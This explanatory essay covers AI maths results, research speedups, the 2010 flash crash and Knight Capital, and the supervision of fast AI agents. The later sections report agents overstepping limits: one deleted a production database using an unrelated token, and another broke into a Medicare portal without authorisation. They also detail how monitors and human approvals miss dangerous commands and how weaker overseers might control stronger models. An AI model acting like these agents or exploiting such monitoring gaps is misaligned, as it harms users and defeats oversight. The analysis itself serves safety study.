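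Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. In another 27%, the model settled special cases. When Leech and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. For 42% of the problems, there was a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This kind of checking can pick out a correct proof however many wrong ones the model produces.

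OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The model's actual running time may have been longer or shorter. At the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 54 tokens per second, a single chain of reasoning would produce only about 580,000 tokens in three hours. If the estimate is right and the new model is no faster, it probably ran several chains of reasoning at once.

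Would more time have solved the other 3,600 problems? The three-hour average covers only the successes, so the answer depends on how long the model was allowed to work before it gave up. Consider two possibilities:

- The limit was about six hours, and every problem had the same small chance of being solved in each hour. The successes would then be spread almost evenly over the six hours and average about three. Doubling the limit would raise the number from 372 to about 710.
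- The limit was 24 hours. An average of three would then mean that most successes came early and that the model had got nearly everything it could. Doubling the limit would add very little.

In the first case the model resembles Anna from the earlier example, who keeps solving problems as long as she has time. In the second it resembles Ben, who stops at half. We can't tell which is closer from the average alone, but we could from a list of solution times and the limit.

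At least one result seems to have needed much more computation. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computation. The result would be good evidence that longer runs help if the model had first tried the problem for three hours and failed.

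### What an earlier model did

About two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results by an internal version of its model Astra, on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. It is unclear whether the reported cost is for all ten problems or for each one. The blog thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed "to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which sounds like a total. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reads the figure as less than $2,000 per problem. The average cost per problem was therefore either about $200 or up to $2,000, and the October estimate of $100 to $1,000 overlaps with both.

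Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems Astra failed to solve. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would make the success rate 2%. If the rumour is true, the rate rose more than fourfold by October at a similar cost per result, and most of the gain would have to come from a better model.

That inference is weak because it relies on a rumour, the two sets of problems were different, and the October total includes partial progress. A higher success rate could mean that the later set contained more easy problems. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to run Astra on the October problems with the same budget.

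### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

A much larger run took place in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down by developing a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. OpenAI's October announcement refers to this work when describing its "internal frontier model", so the same model probably produced both sets of results.

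Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures for time and tokens, and the number of agents comes from Scientific American:

| | Average October result | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | almost always 1 | about 10,000 |
| Thinking | equal to about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | 88 hours by the clock |
| Output tokens | roughly 1 to 20 million | about 130 billion |

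The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as an average October result. Very little of this increase could have come from longer reasoning chains. At 54 tokens per second, one agent writing continuously for 88 hours would produce about 17 million tokens, so producing 130 billion would take about 7,600 agents working for 88 hours, or one agent working for 76 years.

But the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, so they could build on each other's findings. They worked more like a large research group than like 10,000 people working alone, and the longest chain of dependent steps could have taken most of the 88 hours. If so, agents that ran 14 times as fast and never had to wait would have finished in a little over six hours. We can't tell from these figures whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof in a month, or whether one agent would have found it at all.

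According to Willison, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, before a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 and had a proof by September 5. On the surface, a better model and far more computation appear to have reduced a year's work to four days.

But OpenAI began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set that includes Navier–Stokes. Spending millions of dollars on a problem makes much more sense if you know it can probably be solved. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its publication. It also says that, "while unlikely", it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two teams also proved different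 results about the related Euler equations. With so many differences, we can't tell how much of the time saved was due to the better model, the number of agents or the rumour.

### A proof on the third day

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum speedups rely on a hidden pattern in the input, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis suspected that on random inputs, without such a pattern, the advantage would be modest. They reduced the question to one about polynomials. Take a polynomial of degree *d* whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If its value varies by a reasonable amount, the conjecture says that at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it:

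influence ≥ 1 / (a fixed polynomial in *d*)

The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, so it holds even when there are billions of them.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, dates the conjecture to 2009 and recalls a 2019 proof attempt that turned out to be wrong. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof, with a complete formalization in Lean, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). PSI's research system ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

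The run took more than two days to produce a proof. At three times the speed, the same steps would have produced it on the first day. More speed would therefore have given a system that could already solve the problem its proof sooner, but we can't tell from this run whether an earlier model would have found one in three days, or even in thirty.

Indirect evidence suggests that the model's ability mattered more than its speed. Seventeen years is about 2,000 times as long as three days, but earlier language models also wrote far faster than people, and the conjecture remained open. If fast writing had been enough, one of them might have solved it. The argument would be stronger if we knew that someone had let an earlier model work on the problem for days.

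### Research that has to wait for experiments

Proving a theorem is almost all thinking, so faster thinking shortens nearly the whole project. Most research also involves waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or a model to finish training. Amdahl's law, introduced at the start with the cartoon time chamber, gives the limit that this waiting places on the overall speedup.

Take a project that lasts 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the 60 days shrink to 0.6 but the 40 remain:

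100 / (40 + 0.6) ≈ 2.46

The project finishes just under 2.5 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would only raise that to 2.5 times, so thinking even faster would add almost nothing.

Better thinking can get past this limit by making some experiments unnecessary. The table shows how much sooner the same project finishes if its researchers choose their experiments more carefully.

| Experiments needed | Normal thinking speed | 100 times faster |
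|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.0 times | 2.5 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 4.9 times |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 22 times |

At normal thinking speed, halving the number of experiments saves only 20 of the 100 days. Once thinking is very fast, nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments, so halving their number nearly doubles the pace of the whole project. Faster thinking therefore makes good judgement about experiments more valuable.

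### How much faster would AI research go?

AI research is a much-debated case because its experiments need computer chips, which are expensive and slow to build. If AI systems did the thinking, they might work much faster than people while the supply of chips stayed nearly the same.

In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI able to do all the coding in AI research would make algorithms improve about 5 times as fast. Many copies of this AI would run at once, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. They estimate that an AI able to do the whole job of the best human researcher would raise the figure from 5 to about 25. This second AI would also decide which experiments to run, so the increase depends on judgement as well as speed. Even the factor of 30 isn't purely a measure of thinking speed, since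 an engineer can also finish sooner by making fewer mistakes.

The economist Ege Erdil is much more sceptical in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He argues that research effort and computing power complement each other, so adding many AI researchers without adding chips would soon leave them unable to run enough experiments.

Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, thinking can't replace experiments at all. In a standard model, making the thinking *k* times faster with the same computing power speeds up research by a factor of

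(*w* + (1 − *w*) × *k*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and *w* is the weight of experiments. Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5. With a weight of 0.4 and thinking 100 times faster, the formula gives very different answers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research goes faster by |
|---|---|
| 0 | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times |
| 1 | 16 times |
| 2.6 | 46 times |

(At 0 and 1, where the formula itself breaks down, the figures are the values it approaches.)

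Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which would support the optimists. A second version accounted for the growth of the largest models, which increases the computing power needed to run an experiment at full scale. It gave an elasticity close to zero, so the same data are consistent with both a huge speedup and almost none.

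The second version is the better guide if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments on the largest models. If small experiments are usually informative enough, a fixed supply of chips can run many of them, and fast thinkers would have plenty of results to work with. Past data can't fully settle this, because no company has had researchers who think 100 times faster than its current staff. A company could get some evidence now by cutting the computing power of a few randomly chosen teams to a tenth and measuring how much their progress slows.

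## The 2010 flash crash and the five-second pause

A trading program's order can become a sale before anyone has looked at it, whereas a program that quickly writes a bad proof does little harm because someone can check the proof before relying on it. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in under five minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered almost as fast. Exchanges had timed the trades to the second or better, so the "flash crash" is a well-measured case of simple programs acting faster than their supervisors.

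The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and each contract was then worth about $55,000. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote much of the joint report in *The Flash Crash*, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) add detail in a separate paper with the same title.

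| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for the asset manager Waddell & Reed |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast trading firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number that morning, and CME's computer pauses trading |
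| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sell for one cent |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back where it was before the steep fall |

The selling program's only rule was to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. The sale took about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, the same firm had once spent more than five hours on a sale of this size, using traders and programs that took price and time into account.

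The one-cent trades involved little judgement. Some dealers had posted placeholder offers to buy at a cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the other buy orders disappeared, automatic sell orders matched with the placeholders. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

### How five seconds could be enough

Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next stop order, and a fast exchange can complete this chain of sales before buyers elsewhere respond. Duffy (2010), then CME's chairman, told the Senate that just before the pause the E-mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Sales of only 1,100 contracts caused this drop.

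CME's computer paused trading when a cascade of stop orders threatened to move the E-mini by more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened as it does each day, with an auction that set a single price from all the orders received.

Suppose buyers willing to pay 1,070 send in orders for 200 contracts a second, and someone wants to sell 1,000 contracts at once. In continuous trading, the seller can sell only a few contracts at 1,070, to the buyers already waiting, and has to accept much lower prices for the rest. After a five-second pause, orders for 1,000 contracts have accumulated, and the whole sale can go through at 1,070.

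The pause can work even if nobody knows why the price fell. Programs that compare prices in different markets can respond in a fraction of a second, and a person who has already decided what the index is worth only has to enter an order. But the pause can't create buyers. If bad news has made everyone want to sell, sell orders also accumulate during the pause and the market reopens lower.

### Did the pause end the crash?

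CME Group, the exchange's owner, testified that the E-mini had moved almost in step with share prices until the pause. The E-mini then stopped falling, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. The comparison is useful, though CME had an obvious interest in making it.

Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. Traders were therefore seeing old prices without knowing it, and some may have stopped buying because they no longer trusted the data. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after CME's pause, the reports were labeled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for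 the recovery. The pause and the labels came so close together that we can't tell from this crash alone which explanation is right.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to the large sale and to a market in which traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. CME Group (2010) objected that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

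Those figures don't rule out the sale as a cause, because the program had already sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and other traders had to hold them. Kirilenko and colleagues classified more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour. The 16 fastest intermediaries, which buy and sell all day but hold few contracts, never held more than about 4,000 combined. Slower market makers held at most 1,500. From 2:32 until the pause, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. That is close to the program's total, so without the program, long-term buying and selling would have been roughly equal, assuming everyone else behaved the same.

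The fast traders' contribution is less clear. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published paper, they emphasise instead that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. Both findings can be true. Shortly before the pause, fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought minutes earlier, while the slower market makers kept theirs, and prices dropped further. On a normal day, the same selling would have found plenty of buyers.

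Fast traders can also profit from speed without judging better what anything is worth. In the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58% of such purchases just before the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues say this fits "quote sniping", in which a fast trader buys at an outdated price before the slower seller can withdraw the offer. This advantage comes only from being faster than others, so a trader would gain none of it by speeding up if everyone else sped up by the same amount.

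Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, puts more weight on a break in the link between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is more expensive, which connects a seller in Chicago with buyers in New York. Seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing began to differ more than usual between markets, a sign that this link had weakened and that a large seller could reach only local buyers.

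In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Menkveld's co-author Bart Yueshen calls the seller a victim who bore an estimated cost of $98.6 million to $229.8 million. At the worst point, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Fast firms usually take such a profit at once, so they probably lacked confidence in the prices, or money they were willing to risk, rather than speed.

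In 2015, American authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and that the joint report's explanation fits the data.

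### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, did similar damage to the firm itself. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing its order-routing software for a new trading programme, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders contained a marker that switched it on. The old function split each customer's order into smaller ones but no longer counted how many shares it had already traded, so it did not stop once the order was filled.

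The software made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had some warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and going over it did not stop any orders.

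The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function as well. They had far more than five seconds to find the fault, but their first diagnosis was wrong, and the software kept trading while they looked. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block on orders at $2 million would have stopped the trading almost immediately, without any diagnosis.

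None of this software was clever. It did so much damage because it repeated a simple mistake very fast:

loss = trades per second × average loss per trade × seconds until someone stops it

Knight lost about $115 per trade, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. A clerk making the same mistake once every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000. The clerk's loss would probably have been even smaller, because Knight made enough trades to move prices against itself. The program's decisions were no better than the clerk's, so its speed multiplied the loss. The same could happen with an AI agent that acts faster than people can review its work.

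### The rules that followed

American regulators and exchanges introduced or tightened three kinds of automatic protection:

| Protection | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | A share price is about to move too far from its average over the last five minutes, typically 5% for large companies | Blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
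| Market-wide halts | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Usually stops all share trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the rest of the day at the third |
| Pre-trade limits | An order looks mistaken, or would take a broker or customer over a set limit | Stops the order before it reaches the exchange |

CME also kept its short pauses and added new ones. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) describes a newer version that lasts a few seconds and likewise lets customers enter, change and cancel orders.

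The SEC had adopted the rule on pre-trade limits in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight's software failed. Knight had several checks on orders, but not enough at the last point before orders were sent to the market. In October 2013 the SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule. The case shows that a firm can review its own controls, conclude that they satisfy the rule, and still leave its fastest system without adequate control. It provides little evidence about how well such limits work when a firm has them.

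Price bands were tested on August 24, 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the new rules proved inadequate, as the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. The bands set off more than a thousand pauses. They prevented one-cent trades, but pausing a fund and the shares it holds at different times makes it harder for arbitrageurs to realign their prices. If Menkveld is right about 2010, a pause in one market can weaken the connection that keeps prices stable in the others. This fits the warning in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) that the reforms should help but had not ruled out another crash with a different trigger.

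The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 never reached the 13% level, but on three of those days it closed down more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. Investors had genuine bad news to consider, so we shouldn't expect a 15-minute halt to have reversed the fall.

The effect of halts is hard to measure because they happen only after steep falls, which often partly reverse anyway. A fairer test would compare days when prices just reached the threshold with days when they just missed it, but market-wide halts are too rare for that. Short pauses in futures are more common. Bloomberg's *Flood of U.S. Futures Selling Forces CME Group to Halt Trading* reports several pauses after stock-index futures fell only 1.9% in evening trading.

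### Can a halt make people sell sooner?

Halts may also bring on the falls they are meant to stop. Suppose the market is down 4.5% and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 5%. An investor who needs cash today has to sell now or risk being unable to sell. If enough investors do this, they push the market down 5% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, for example, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day and again three days later, both times because losses went from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Shares were falling for other reasons too, but the narrow gap between the two levels gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly.

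A five-second pause gives traders much less reason to sell early, since almost nobody needs cash that urgently. A longer halt allows more time for judgement, but it also makes being locked in more costly, which gives traders more reason to sell before it starts.

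## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, and chooses each one based on the last result. A person supervising an agent has to notice an action, recognise that it is bad and stop the agent, which keeps working in the meantime.

### Delays and backlogs

If the agent works at a steady pace, then

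actions before anyone intervenes = actions per minute × minutes to notice and decide

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rates each conversation within 30 minutes of its end. In that time, an agent that has moved on to another task and runs a command every ten seconds can run 180 more commands. At 14 times that speed, about the largest speedup OpenAI sells, it could run 2,520. The monitor would then have to respond within about two minutes to limit the agent to 180 commands.

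The formula is most useful when harm builds up over many actions. A single action, such as deleting a company's only copy of its data, can do all its harm at once, so a check has to come before it.

Checking actions in advance can create a backlog:

backlog growth per day = flagged actions per day − flagged actions reviewed per day

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents that its staff were using. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reasons about each flagged action, cut this to 0.4%.

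In Anthropic's system, a blocked agent usually looks for another route without involving anyone. But suppose a company with 10,000 actions a day sent every flag to one employee, who could review one a minute for eight hours, or 480 a day. With only the fast stage, the backlog after 20 working days would be

20 × (850 − 480) = 7,400 flags

which is more than 15 days' work. With both stages, the employee would finish in 40 minutes each day.

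Queues also form when reviewers keep up on average, because flags tend to arrive in bunches. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time until a flag is dealt with is

1 / (flags reviewed per hour − flags arriving per hour)

| Flags arriving per hour | Average time for a reviewer who can clear 60 an hour |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
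| 59 | 1 hour |

A team that wants quick answers therefore needs reviewers who are idle for much of the day. Without them, the agent either waits and loses the benefit of its speed, or continues, in which case the delay has to be included in the first formula again.

OpenAI's monitor keeps the review queue short by sending few cases to humans. IT Brief Australia reports that it produced about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of agent runs over five months, or about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether the monitor catches problems that employees miss.

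By September 2026 there was much more to review. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Reviewing 20,000 episodes at half an hour each would take five people a year of full-time work.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using and which was hosted by Railway. Both the founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*) and Railway have published accounts of the incident.

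| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the database and its backups with one command, in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane publicly alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday 25 April | Customers arrive to collect cars, and the rental businesses have no record of their bookings |
| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
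| Friday 1 May | Railway announces that customers can undo such deletions for 48 hours |

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and it found an access token in an unrelated file that let it do so. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data.

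The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but admits that its setup process didn't make it obvious which to choose.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is plausible, but a model writes such explanations after it acts, so they may not describe what led to the action.

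The agent's speed contributed little to the damage. At a tenth of the speed, the deletion would have taken 90 seconds, still far less than the ten minutes Crane took to raise the alarm. The incident started with the agent's poor judgement, and excessive permissions let it delete the database on a bad guess. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

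The lack of an undo option mattered just as much. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them immediately. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). If the programming interface had also kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, PocketOS could have had its data back before the rental offices opened on Saturday.

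### The Medicare breach

Two months later, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Most of the timeline comes from documents released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds later steps from the Guardian's reporting. Times are local to Canberra, where it was already 19 June.

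| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into non-public parts of the service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the security flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
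| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, and its emailed report then went unread for a day and a half. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

OpenAI had given an experimental model, acting as an agent, the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and, without authorisation, ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, and it apologised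 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Slowing the agent down would hardly have helped here either. It got in within about an hour, and OpenAI recorded the breach about 1,300 hours later. An agent 100 times slower would have taken about four days, still finishing about seven weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. The causes were poor judgement about how far to pursue an answer, internet access without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and a security flaw in the government's server.

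The volume of records contributed to the delay in finding the breach. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the hour in question was a tiny part of the record. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

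Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The extra weeks didn't produce a complete account. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early, incomplete warning would have let Services Australia fix the flaw about a month sooner.

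### How well people review at volume

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users to approve many commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review such requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

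Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

These people worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer guarding a live database might be much more careful. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reaches 50 requests, since people who approve everything without reading get through more of them. And Anthropic, which paid for the study, was about to make the automated reviewer the default in its product. Even so, real users could do much better than the 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

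Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is a better clue to how closely they review. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Users seem to pay more attention to a few decisions about what the agent will do than to a long series of decisions about single commands.

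Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. About 62% of users had at some point switched off approvals or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore end up with less oversight than one that requires it only for the most serious actions.

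Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The comparison wasn't randomized, so people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### What the safeguards cost

Crane argues that a destructive command should need a confirmation the agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. This would probably have saved PocketOS's data, since a message about deleting a production database is hard to mistake for routine. Confirmations interrupt people, so they work best when irreversible actions are rare and easy to identify. They aren't always easy to identify. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's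 code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

A delay before a deletion becomes final uses some storage and frustrates anyone who needs data gone immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) justifies its 48-hour window by noting that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes straight to the next one. The window is long enough for an accident that someone notices in ten minutes, but OpenAI took 27 times as long to record the Medicare breach. Undoing a deletion also can't take back information that an agent has already read or sent. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, as with the trading pauses after the flash crash.

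A rate limit helps when an agent repeats a mistake, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where one command did all the damage. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes in roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster, and an automated reviewer blocked it. Without that block, a limit of ten pods a minute and a supervisor who responded in five minutes would have kept the loss to 50 pods. But the same limit would make a legitimate shutdown of 2,000 pods take more than three hours.

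An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets an agent work at full speed because its mistakes stay inside. According to Anthropic, sandboxes take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Isolation is also easy to break by accident. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, but a forgotten token gave it access to the production database. Restricting tokens to the task takes less work than any of these measures, but someone has to know in advance what the task will need.

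Automated review costs little per action, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than its user wanted, and the two-stage reviewer missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer caught a larger share in the study with 1,053 testers, but the commands in that study were clearly dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

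Adding a person after the automated reviewer would have helped little in the experiment. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Layers of protection add more when they fail for different reasons, and an undo button works regardless of why the reviewer made a mistake.

### Can a fast reviewer be a weaker one?

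If people are too slow to check a strong model, a weaker but faster model might do it. A 2024 forum post proposed running the stronger model slowly enough for the weaker one to inspect each step. Slowing an agent tenfold gives its overseer time for ten times as many reasoning steps per action, just as making the overseer ten times faster would. The author hoped that a chain of such overseers could keep increasingly capable models under control. However, the author accepted that slow hardware alone would not contain a superintelligence, which could eventually escape.

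In an early test, the author added delays to GPT-3.5's responses while it played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides act continuously, against the easiest computer opponent.

| Average response time | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 7 |
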